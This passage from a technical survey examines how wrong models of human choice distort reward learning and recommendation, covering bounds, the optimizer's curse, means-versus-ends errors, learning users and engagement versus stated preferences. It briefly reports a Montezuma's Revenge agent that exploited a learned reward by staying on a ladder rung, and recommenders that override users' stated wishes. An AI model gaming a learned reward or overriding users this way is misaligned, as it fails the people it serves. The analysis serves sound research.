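The bound is close to the actual error for a learner who opens short videos slightly more often than the model assumes, but it is useless for the tired learner, because the squared error on this scale never exceeds 1 anyway.

A tight bound on θ does not bound regret. Hong and colleagues point out that people infer rewards to use them in new environments, some of which magnify small differences between the inferred and true rewards. The researchers can't bound the loss in performance without knowing the environment. In the documentary example, the best recommendation changes at θ = 0.71, so a true value of 0.70 and an estimate of 0.73 lead to different choices. How much the mistake matters depends on the stakes of the decision, which are not part of the theorem.

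Their experiments support the optimistic theorem for several plausible biases. In small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip the wrong way or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a craft onto a landing pad, the agent had to infer the pad's position from how simulated pilots flew when they misjudged the craft's acceleration or were still learning. In all these tests, small errors in the choice model produced small errors in θ.

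The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate their pooled play. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the agent a series of choice models, from near-optimal play to the imitation of the humans, and its estimate of the pad's position improved as the model became more like the human players. This is encouraging, but a designer faces a harder problem. Each better model in the experiment mixed in more of the behaviour that generated the data, so every step was in the right direction. A designer who adds a theory of tiredness to a recommender can't be sure that it brings the model closer to how users actually behave.

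### Why Skalse and Abate are less hopeful

In Skalse and Abate's 2022 framework, the agent has unlimited data and so observes the person's exact behaviour. It picks a reward function that would produce that behaviour under its assumed model. Skalse and Abate then ask whether this reward function is equivalent to the true one. Equivalence could mean that the two have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. Because a policy may choose at random between options, the stricter standard also depends on the relative sizes of the gaps in value between options.

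The Boltzmann model can meet the weaker standard even when a person's mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann formula. It identifies the best policies correctly as long as the person takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best ones most often. A learner who opened short videos on 40% of evenings would meet this condition. The tired learner doesn't, because on most evenings they choose the option that is worse for them.

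By the stricter standard, the only error the Boltzmann model tolerates is a wrong β, because rescaling the utilities makes up for it without changing any rankings. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same result, provided the rescaled reward is within the range the agent allows. β could matter so much in the documentary example because the two kinds of user have fixed utilities, which can't be rescaled to make up for a wrong β.

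Skalse and Abate (2024) replace the yes-or-no standard with a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if any reward function is possible, no continuous choice model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee a distance below 1 when the observed behaviour differs even slightly from what the model predicts.

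This can happen when users are nearly indifferent. Suppose one user prefers the documentary by 0.01 and another prefers short videos by 0.01. With β = 0.35, they open short videos on 49.9% and 50.1% of evenings, respectively, so a tiny error in the choice model is enough to make the recommender mistake one for the other. The distance between them is 1 because their rankings are opposite, but they are almost identical by the squared distance that Hong and colleagues use. Squared distance seems the better guide to harm here, because the wrong recommendation lowers either user's utility by only 0.01. But it depends on the scale of the utilities, and Skalse and Abate rightly object that it can be large for two reward functions that agree on every ranking.

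They also prove that an agent with the wrong discount rate, which sets how much a person values later rewards relative to immediate ones, can make large errors however close its rate is to the true one. Suppose a user can give up 1,000 units of utility today for 1,111 tomorrow. Someone who values tomorrow at 0.9 times today is indifferent. An agent that assumes 0.91 calculates a gain of about 11, so to explain the user's indifference, it infers that they dislike the deal by 11 units for some other reason. If the amounts were ten times larger, the inferred dislike would be 111. The same paper has a similar theorem about errors in the agent's model of how actions affect the world.

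Hong and colleagues, by contrast, show that the error in predicted behaviour grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount rate. Both results can be true because they cover different sets of preferences. Hong and colleagues cap the size of the rewards, which rules out ever-larger rewards that almost cancel. Their bound on θ also assumes strong log-concavity, which can't hold if two values of θ predict the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, some of which will always predict the same behaviour as each other. They acknowledge that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the set would still have to contain the true reward function.

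Under narrower assumptions, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) gives a method whose bias from an inexact model of the world shrinks with the square root of the agent's error about the current state, provided that people's comparisons follow the assumed choice model.

The assumptions of Hong and colleagues seem more realistic for a film recommender that estimates a dozen weights from varied choices. The warnings of Skalse and Abate matter more for an assistant that tries to infer someone's goals from months of behaviour, because many combinations of goals and patience could explain the same behaviour.

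### Uneven attention

Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that the closest hypothesis can get a ranking wrong even when the user usually chooses correctly. Xing studies the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model for choices between two options, and lets β vary from one pair to another because some differences are easy to notice and others take effort. This variation can make the inferred ranking wrong, whereas a wrong β that is the same for every pair only rescales the inferred utilities.

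In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. We can think of A as an accurate documentary, B as a slick but shallow one and C as a dull clip. A viewer easily sees that B is better than C but has trouble noticing what makes A better than either.

| Pair | Log odds of choosing the better item | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.4 | 60% |
| A or C | 0.4 | 60% |
| B or C | 2.0 | 88% |

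In every pair, the viewer usually picks the better item. But no single set of scores can reproduce all three rows, because A's lead over C would have to be 2.4, the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, rather than 0.4. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives the closest compromise, in which the viewer's consistent choice of B over C pulls B's score above A's. This happens even when the agent sees each pair equally often, so more of the same comparisons only make it more confident in the wrong ranking.

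A more flexible model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Xing proves that if attention and default habits can vary freely between pairs of items, any set of utilities can fit the observed choices. A 50:50 split in choices might mean that two items are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that people rarely notice.

Low attention makes data less informative even when the model is right. Xing shows that when attention is low, the number of choices needed to tell which of two items is better grows at least in proportion to 1/(β²δ²), where δ is the size of the difference between them. If β falls to a tenth of its value, the agent needs about a hundred times as many choices.

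Xing found some evidence of inconsistent comparisons in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from pairs of language models. The votes contained more circular patterns than chance would explain if each model had a single score (p = 0.008). But the misfit was small, at about 0.003 bits per comparison, and pooling votes from different people and prompts could have caused it. The data therefore show that a single score is not exactly right, but not that uneven attention reverses many rankings in practice.

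### Collecting a different kind of evidence

Some other records contain information that choices lack. Xing also analysed data from 25 people who judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference between the bars. Their response times carried a little more, falling from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. A recommender could likewise record how long people hesitate, although they may pause over a film for reasons unrelated to how close the decision is.

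More data is also of limited help when users are still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people whose average regret falls towards zero with practice. An agent that assumes only this can infer which action they prefer in each situation, but generally nothing about how they rank the others. A course site might therefore infer a student's favourite course but have no basis for suggesting an alternative when it is full.

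*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning the link between behaviour and rewards from tasks where the rewards are already known. A video service could approximate this by asking some users to rate their evenings, then checking how often the people who valued learning had opened short videos. It might find the 70% figure and use it in place of its assumed 20%.

Even with the right figure, it would take many evenings of clicks to tell a tired learner from a relaxer. The natural log-odds shift by 0.028 a night, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 106 evenings on average. If the user is no longer tired by morning and then chooses as the Boltzmann model with β = 0.35 predicts, one morning choice of the documentary shifts the odds as much as about 56 evenings of clicks.

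## How a wrong belief becomes a bad recommendation

An error in the user model harms the user only if it changes what the recommender does. In the documentary example, the expected utilities of the two options differ by 14p − 4. Let p now be the well-founded probability that the user is a learner, meaning the probability a correct choice model would give on the same evidence. If a recommender that uses a different probability picks the option with the lower expected utility, the user loses |14p − 4| in utility on average.

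| Well-founded P(learner) | Agent's P(learner) | Agent's recommendation | Expected loss from the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | documentary | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.27 | short videos | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | short videos | 8.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | documentary | 2.6 |

Mistaking a probability of 0.90 for 0.40 is harmless because both are above the threshold of 2/7, so the recommendation stays the same. The recommendation does change if 0.30 is mistaken for 0.27, but the two options are almost equally good at that point. The loss from an error of size e in the probability is at most 14e here, so small errors do little harm even when they cross the threshold. Large errors can do more harm when the user is probably a learner.

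These losses are in addition to the regret that even a perfect reasoner would incur on the same evidence. For the tired learner, the well-founded probability after three openings is 0.40, so recommending short videos has an expected loss of 1.6 a night. That loss rises to 4.0 after ten evenings and 9.2 after a hundred. The agent recommends short videos throughout, but it falls further behind what it could have done with its evidence.

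Whether an error is harmless also depends on the other options, so a user model that is accurate enough for one catalogue may not be accurate enough for another. Suppose the service adds a 20-minute documentary worth 7 to both kinds of user. The full documentary is now best only when p is above 0.5, and short videos only when p is below 0.125. If the agent mistakes 0.90 for 0.40, it now recommends the 20-minute documentary and loses 2.4. If it mistakes 0.30 for 0.27, it loses nothing.

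### Picking the best-looking of many options

A recommender with a large catalogue estimates the value of each item and recommends the item with the highest estimate. An item can rank first because it is good or because the recommender has overestimated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option should therefore be expected to turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose every item is worth 5 to the user and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the top-ranked of 10 items will look worth about 6.5, and the top-ranked of 100 about 7.5.

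That gap is disappointment, which is different from regret. Regret is zero in this example because no other item would have been better. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing the best treatment in a randomised experiment, makes the general point that regret is zero exactly when the chosen option is truly the best. This can happen even when the estimates are badly wrong.

Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper gives figures for three options as the gaps between their true values grow, again with errors of standard deviation 1. The regret column adds the user's average loss, assuming the true values are evenly spaced.

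| Gap between true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

Disappointment falls steadily as the options differ more, but regret rises and then falls. Regret is highest when the options differ enough to matter but not enough for the recommender to tell them apart reliably.

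The curse does more harm when the recommender's estimates are more accurate for some items than for others. Suppose a user has watched one series for years, and the recommender correctly estimates its value at 7. The other items in the catalogue are obscure, and each is worth 5 and estimated with the same errors as before. The chance that at least one of them looks better than the series is 21% if there are 10 obscure items and 90% if there are 100. Expected regret rises from 0.4 to 1.8, so a larger catalogue makes the recommendations worse even though none of the estimates is biased.

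Smith and Winkler propose starting with a prior over the true values, treating each estimate as evidence, and ranking the options by their posterior means. Suppose films are worth 5 on average to this user, with a standard deviation of 1. One film has an estimate of 6.5 with a typical error of 0.5, and another has an estimate of 7.5 with a typical error of 2. The posterior means are 6.2 and 5.5, so the first film now ranks higher. If both estimates had been equally reliable, the correction would have moved both the same proportion of the way toward 5, and the recommender would have picked the same film but predicted its value more accurately.

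An agent that maximises expected utility under its posterior already makes this correction, so the optimizer's curse is not an argument against a Bayesian recommender whose user model is right. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that explains the remedy, objects that the corrected numbers still depend on prior estimates and on assumptions about their errors, so the correction may hide old mistakes. This objection is serious when the choice model is wrong. If the agent mistakes temptation for preference, it will overestimate how much the user values every tempting item. Those items will fill the top of the list, and shrinking all the estimates equally will leave them there.

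More data does not solve this either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulated matching refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, in a setting where no way of assigning people could do better than random assignment. A standard method fitted a model to past outcomes, chose the assignments that looked best and used model predictions to estimate the improvement. It reported gains of around 60%, although the true gain was zero.

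Bastani and colleagues prove that the false gain in such estimates can be arbitrarily large even when the model predicts past data accurately and designers use separate data to choose the policy and to evaluate it. Designers often cite one or both of these conditions to defend their estimates. However, the model's errors may be small in the situations that the old policy produced and much larger in those that the new policy leads to. In a recommender, the larger errors would be on items that it has rarely shown to this kind of user.

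The simulation shows that predicted benefits can be false. It does not show that users receive worse assignments, since every assignment in it was equally good, or that the real matching programmes fail. Bastani and colleagues report that, after they shared their criticism, one of the teams behind those programmes produced estimates that do not rely on a model, to establish its gains rigorously. A designer should still give little weight to a recommender's own forecast of how much users will benefit, because the errors that shaped the recommendations may also shape the forecast.

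### A means mistaken for an end

When one recommendation leads to the next, a small error about what the user values can repeat forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) starts with an assistant that sees someone choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for healthier ice cream.

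The paper's main example has three states: a common state, an unpleasant means and a valuable end. It could describe a course website where a student is waiting for a project they would love to do, but each project requires some dull preparation.

| State | Reward per day | What happens if the agent moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Common: no project open | 0 | A project opens with probability ε; otherwise the student keeps waiting |
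| Means: preparation | −1 | The student does the project the next day |
| End: the project | M | The student goes back to waiting |

In the first two states, the agent can also choose to stay. If ε = 0.01, M = 100 and the agent always moves on, the student waits 100 days on average, prepares for one day and spends one day on the project. A cycle therefore takes 102 days on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 a day, which is the best possible average.

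Now suppose the agent's reward estimates are all correct except that it assigns 5 instead of −1 to a day of preparation. With these estimates, a full cycle earns 105 in 102 days, or 1.03 a day, while recommending preparation every day earns 5 a day. The agent would therefore keep the student preparing and never suggest the project. The student's true average would be −1 a day, the worst possible.

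Staying in preparation looks better than moving on whenever the agent credits it with more than εM/(1 + ε), which is 0.99 here, so a credit of 5 is more than enough. An error of two points is therefore enough to turn the best policy into the worst, even though the project is worth 100.

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make such errors dangerous: the user can't return to the valuable state often, and a state that leads to it is easy to stay in but unpleasant or unrewarding in itself. When the user can return to the valuable state more easily, the same kind of error may be harmless. For example, with ε = 1/15 and M = 20, an agent that assigns preparation a value of 1 still recommends the project, because a full cycle seems to earn 1.24 a day.

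The proof covers only the three-state example, and in the course version the student could ignore the recommendations and open the project anyway. The danger is greater when an assistant acts on the user's behalf, or when the user relies on the recommender to find out what is available.

This kind of error can easily arise from how agents learn preferences. In a common method, people watch pairs of short clips of behaviour and choose the clip they prefer in each pair. The method assumes that they choose by adding up the rewards within each clip. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) give the example of a robot that should reach a treasure. If neither clip shows the robot arriving, people should be indifferent between them under this assumption, but in practice they would prefer the clip in which it moves closer.

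Marklund and colleagues analyse what happens when people take the future into account in this way but the agent assumes they don't. If each comparison is between two possible next steps from the same state, then with unlimited data the agent learns each state's long-run value instead of its reward. In the course example, it would assign about 97 to preparation, about 99 to the project and 0 to waiting. It would then recommend preparation for ever, and would do so for any project worth more than about 1.01. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and long-run value.

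Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where completing a level requires using a ladder to get a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that learned its reward function from human feedback, climbed to the top rung and stayed there. They attribute this to the learned reward function, which gave credit for reaching a promising position.

One remedy is to change the choice model. Van Roy describes a version that adds the long-run value of the final state to each clip's score, so that the agent can estimate reward and value separately from people's choices. Another is to take back any points the agent gets for progress. If it gains 6 points when preparation starts and loses them when preparation ends, it earns nothing extra by staying in preparation. Marklund and colleagues credit Ng and colleagues (1999) with a general method for rewarding progress without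 changing which policies are best.

One kind of wrong reward function is harmless, but only if the agent learns it exactly. Suppose the agent learns how much worse each action is than the best one available, and mistakes this for the reward. The best action always scores zero and every other action scores less, so the best policy stays the same. Marklund and colleagues cite Knox and colleagues (2024), who make this point but also find that agents do poorly when they learn these scores only approximately. A slight overestimate can give a useless action a positive score, which an agent can then keep collecting by repeating the action.

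### Better preference models and no better output

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan et al., 2025) tests whether more accurate personal reward models, which are programs that score text for one user, make language models better at writing for that user. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it gives the higher score to whichever of two responses the user preferred. But the reward model also has to guide the writing. In the method the paper tests, a language model proposes several next words (or parts of words), and the system picks the one with the highest combined score from the two models.

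They therefore also measured "policy accuracy", how often this combined score ranks the preferred response higher. They compared the two measures using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. On a dataset of preferences between summaries, τ was 0.31 with the smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 with two larger ones. On PRISM, a more varied dataset, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.29.

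On the summaries, a method called LoRE, which describes each user as a mixture of a few basic reward functions, scored 83% as a reward model and 81% as a guide to writing. Another method scored 77% as a reward model but only 50% to 55% as a guide. The language models scored 62% to 65% without a reward model, so adding this one made them worse at recognising what users preferred.

Ranking two existing responses is easier than writing a good new one, so Rezk and colleagues built a test in which a model writes titles for researchers' abstracts. The table shows results with the largest language model they used, which has seven billion parameters. Word overlap measures how closely the wording of the generated title matches the researcher's own title, so higher is better.

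| What guided the writing | Accuracy as a reward model | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model for all users | 85% | 46.0 |
| LoRE | 66% | 46.0 |
| A variant of LoRE | 85% | 41.1 |
| Nothing | – | 45.5 |
| Relevant examples of the user's preferences in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The shared model was 19 points more accurate than LoRE, but the titles were no better. Putting examples in the prompt worked best. The result for the variant of LoRE differed widely between runs, so its low average may be partly bad luck. Using each reward model to score its own results would have missed all this. The shared model scored its own titles above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although the gain in word overlap was only half a point. As in the refugee simulation, the same model both chose the outputs and assessed them.

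Accurate beliefs about users may still be useful despite these results. Each value of τ is based on only about eight methods, so the estimates are rough. Word overlap is also a narrow measure, since a researcher might have been happy with a very different title. Rezk and colleagues tested only one way of using reward models to guide writing. That method needs a score for every unfinished sentence, but most of the reward models were trained on complete responses. So some of the failure probably comes from turning the belief into action, in which case a more accurate reward model would not fix that part.

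### Users who are still finding out what they like

A recommender can also do harm by treating a user's early experiments as settled tastes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) simulates a user with four options. Each option gives a reward of 1 with some unknown probability, and otherwise 0. In each of 50 rounds, the user asks for an option, and an assistant provides either that option or another. The user sees the reward, but the assistant sees only the requests.

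The researchers trained some assistants on the user's actual way of learning, and another on users who already knew the best option and only occasionally asked for a different one. The table shows how much each assistant changed the total reward over 50 rounds, compared with leaving the user alone.

| How the user learns | Assistant has the right model | Assistant assumes the user already knows |
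|---|---|---|
| Usually asks for the option with the best record so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a reward, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Asks for each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that ignored the user's learning was worse than no help in four of the five cases. Suppose a viewer's first documentary happens to be poor, so they ask for short videos instead. An assistant that assumes they know their own tastes will provide whatever they ask for most often. The viewer then never sees a good documentary and has no reason to ask for one. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a user and an assistant can get stuck like this permanently, with a loss per round that never shrinks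 to zero.

In one variant, the assistant could either choose an option itself or let the user choose. An assistant that allowed for users still learning their tastes first tried various options so that the user could learn about them. It then watched what the user chose, and finally provided what seemed best. The assistant that assumed settled tastes skipped the first stage.

The assistant could sometimes help even with the wrong model of how users learn. An assistant that assumed users ask for the option with the best record also helped the next three kinds of user in the table, though it made the nearly optimal kind worse off. Other mistakes about how people learn did harm. The first kind of user, for example, benefited only when the assistant had exactly the right model.

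How well a user learns alone doesn't determine how easy they are to help. A user who repeats a choice after a reward and switches after a failure does poorly alone, because they never settle on the best option. But each of their requests shows whether the last option gave a reward, which is the information the assistant needs. With help, these users had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy.

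In a separate test, the researchers measured what an observer would infer from a user's first five choices. For three of the five user strategies, an observer who assumed that the user already knew the best option gave the true rewards a lower probability density than the prior did. The inference was worst for the user who favours options that might turn out well, yet this was the only user helped by the assistant that made the same assumption. The comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers trained the assistants directly to increase reward rather than to compute these beliefs.

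The strategy in that exception comes from research on how people behave in such tasks, so ignoring learning may harm real users less than the other four rows suggest. The study had no human participants, and the tastes of its simulated users never changed. Its results are therefore better evidence that an assistant can make a learning user worse off than of how often recommenders do so.

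## When behaviour and stated wishes disagree

People sometimes tell a recommender what they want, and it may not match what they open. Suppose the tired learner opens short videos three evenings in a row and then types "I want to learn more this month". The agent still assumes that learners open short videos on 20% of evenings, so the three openings have left the odds that this user is a learner at 1 to 64. The agent needs a choice model for the message too. Say it assumes that learners write such messages three times as often as relaxers. (The ratio isn't higher because many people who just want to relax feel that they ought to learn something.)

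| | Agent assumes learners open short videos on 20% of evenings | Agent assumes 70%, which is right for this user |
|---|---|---|
| P(learner) after three openings | 0.015 | 0.40 |
| P(learner) after the message | 0.045 | 0.67 |
| Recommendation | short videos | documentary |

With the wrong model of clicks, the message triples the odds but leaves P(learner) far below the threshold of 2/7, so the agent overrides the user's request. To change the recommendation, the message would have to multiply the odds by more than 25.6. Even if every learner wrote such a message, the factor would be that large only if fewer than 4% of relaxers wrote one too. After ten evenings with seven openings, the factor would have to be above 102, so the longer this agent observes the user, the stronger the evidence from a message must be to change the recommendation.

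The message also makes the mistake worse. With the right model of clicks, the expected loss from recommending short videos rises from 1.6 a night before the message to 5.3 after it.

The agent used Bayes' rule to weigh the user's message against clicks that it misread. A little doubt about its reading of the clicks would have been enough to change the result. Suppose it had assumed that one learner in five is tired and opens short videos on 70% of evenings. P(learner) would then have been 0.13 after the three openings and 0.31 after the message, which is just high enough for the agent to choose the documentary.

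Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the message and the clicks are independent for a given type of user, which may not be true. A tired learner who has noticed how they spend their evenings may be especially likely to write such a message, but so may a relaxer who feels guilty.

### Why clicks and statements come apart

Clicks can come from impulse, habit or an item's place on the screen, and stated wishes can mislead for other reasons. Someone who ticks "more documentaries" may be describing the person they would like to be, and may find a documentary every evening tiresome. The question may also be too abstract. Most people would agree that they want to be well informed, but that is little help in predicting whether they want to watch a two-hour documentary tonight. People's wants also change, so a wish stated in January and a conflicting click in March may both have been accurate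 at the time.

### The impulsive and the reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may have loved them, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely refill it. The paper models a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users rather than from greed.

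Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and a visit to a feed of short videos goes as follows.

1. The reflective self decides whether to open the feed, knowing how good a visit is on average.
2. Each video is worth v on average to the reflective self while it still wants to watch. Each one also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.
3. After each video, the reflective self wants another with probability q. Otherwise it is done and gains nothing from later videos.
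4. Each video appeals to the impulsive self with probability p. If it does, the user goes straight on to the next one, whatever the reflective self wants. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides, and leaves if it is done.

The reflective self therefore wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and impulse adds another p/(1 − p):

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

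The last term is there because each extra video lowers the user's utility by W without adding any value. If expected utility would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan call p the "moreishness" of the content, meaning how strongly each item makes people want one more.

Suppose W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the user wants five videos. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its feed more moreish, first with each video's value fixed at 2, then with the value rising with p because more moreish videos are also better.

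| p | Videos watched, v = 2 | Utility, v = 2 | Videos watched, v = 2 + p | Utility, v = 2 + p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0.5 |

When the value is fixed, every increase in p makes sessions longer and the user worse off, until a visit is no longer worthwhile and the user quits. When value rises with p, engagement and utility both rise at first, and utility peaks at about p = 0.55. A platform that kept maximising session length would raise p to about 0.90, where the user watches 14 or 15 videos and gains nothing from the visit.

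Session length alone can't show which of these is happening. With the value fixed at 2, a user with p = 5/6 and a user with p = 0 and q = 0.9 both watch ten videos on average, but the first user's utility is 0 and the second's is 10.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the best content in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while being worth less per item. The second can happen even when the user isn't acting on impulse. If one tutorial takes ten videos worth 1.2 each to teach what another teaches in five worth 2 each, the longer one doubles engagement but lowers utility from 5 to 2. They also show that maximising engagement works well when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

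A platform can look for evidence beyond session length. The content is probably moreish if sessions get longer while fewer people visit, or if many users leave as soon as the feed suggests a break, since the break lets the reflective self decide. The platform could also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare the answer with what they do. In the table, a user who wants five videos but watches nine regrets the extra four.

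The model explains how engagement could mislead a well-meaning platform, but Kleinberg and colleagues don't estimate p for any real platform, so we can't use it to say how often this happens. The model also assumes that people decide deliberately whether to open the feed. The tired learner's mistake is opening it at all, and under the model each of those openings would count as a sign that the visit was worth it. Kleinberg and colleagues also stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones, a normative assumption of the kind that, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued, can't be derived from behaviour alone.

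### Do people endorse what engagement selects?

The best evidence comes from Twitter. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) preregistered their main hypotheses and analysis, then recruited 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

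Readers rated the tweets that the ranking picked slightly higher overall than those in the chronological set (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated its political tweets lower than the chronological political tweets (by 0.18). The ranking also picked angrier tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and left readers feeling angrier (by 0.27), although it made them slightly happier too. According to internal Twitter experiments that Milli and colleagues cite, the same ranking increased the time people spent on the site.

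An engagement-based ranking can hold people's attention with political content that they would rather not see. The overall rating does not support a broader criticism, since people did not, on the whole, dislike what the ranking chose. The study is strong evidence about how the two timelines compare, because each person judged tweets from both and the chronological one already reflected their choice of accounts. It is weaker evidence about lasting effects, because it looked at ten tweets from each timeline at one point in time. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey.

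Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on people's stated preferences, using the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of the roughly twenty they had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, and fewer of its tweets attacked political opponents. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in the engagement-based feed. If people consistently say they would rather not hear from their opponents, a recommender that follows their stated preferences will show them fewer of their opponents' posts.

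People seem to choose more balance when asked what somebody ought to read than when asked whether they want another tweet like the one they were shown. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build an ideal news feed for a fictional person from a pool of 15 posts. Their feeds had about as much political variety as one that ranked the same posts by engagement, and several participants deliberately placed left-wing and right-wing sources together.

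Before the interviews, participants spent one minute with a mock feed of eight posts, reacting as they would on social media. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not engage with those sources significantly more.

This contrast partly reflects how Kim and colleagues chose their sample. They kept only people who had engaged with a low-quality type of post and given that type at most one coin. The study therefore can't show how common the gap is among young adults, which it wasn't designed to measure. One coin is also hardly a rejection, since an even split would give each post 1.25 coins. The two tasks differed in more than whether people acted or stated a wish, because one had a running timer and the other forced people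 to choose between posts.

The study is more useful for showing how people understand the gap between their behaviour and their stated wishes. One participant liked a single conspiracy post and then received a flood of them. Another said that people's political mood can vary from day to day, which would make any fixed setting out of date. Four participants built feeds much like the engagement-based one. Two did so on purpose, and one of them reasoned that a company wants people to stay on its site. The other two wanted trustworthy, educational feeds but didn't know which sources were reliable, so they accidentally chose attention-grabbing posts. Their stated wish was probably sincere, but their choices were a poor guide to it.

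### How much stated interests predict

A high rate of agreement between users' stated interests and their clicks can partly reflect the fact that some categories are popular with almost everyone. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited six months of logs from a mobile news app where users had selected the categories that interested them. For 77.22% of the 698 users with both a profile and usable clicks, the category they clicked on most was one they had selected. When Park compared each user's clicks with another user's selections, the figure was still 61.54%. With random selections of the same size, drawn according to each category's popularity, it was 54.81%. Knowing a user's own selections therefore added roughly 16 to 22 percentage points.

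Park also measured the Jaccard overlap between each user's selected categories and their three most clicked ones. This is the number of categories in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Someone who selects politics, science and sport but mostly clicks on politics, crime and celebrities has one category in common out of five, an overlap of 0.2. The average overlap was 0.228, compared with 0.161 and 0.137 for the two chance comparisons.

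Someone who selects six categories can't score above 0.5, even if everything they click on is in one of them. Many users also had very few clicks, and the average rose to 0.300 among those with at least five. The low average therefore doesn't mean that people mostly read things they don't care about. The audit is good evidence that stated interests identify a user's main subject better than they identify the range of what the user reads.

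Where people clicked may explain some of the rest. Headline sections, which show the news of the day, produced 65.4% of clicks, while category pages produced 14.0%. Users' profiles gave more weight to their most clicked category when the clicks came from category pages (0.195 on average) than from headlines (0.122). A recommender could reasonably treat a click on the science page as better evidence of an interest in science than a click on a science story that led the news. But the audit can't establish that the page caused the difference, because people who use category pages may differ in other ways. Park also had only the users' current profiles, which some of them may have edited after reading. The logs recorded which articles people opened but not whether they read them.

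What people say they want predicts their behaviour better when it is about something concrete. *PRISM* is a public dataset, collected in late 2023, in which people rated how important various qualities of AI responses were to them and then held conversations with language models. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the person rated every answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used 29,347 of these answer ratings, from 1,396 people, to compare how well different kinds of statement predict them. Rating an answer on a 100-point scale takes more thought than a click, so the study is weak evidence about impulsive behaviour.

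The researchers first matched seven of the qualities with features of the text, such as the count of numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative". People who gave a quality higher priority hardly rewarded the matching feature more. On average, the feature's weight rose by 0.09 rating points for each standard deviation of priority, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.30). The researchers then replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the answer. This time, people who cared more about a quality did give higher ratings to models that others considered strong on it, and the corresponding increase was 0.93 points.

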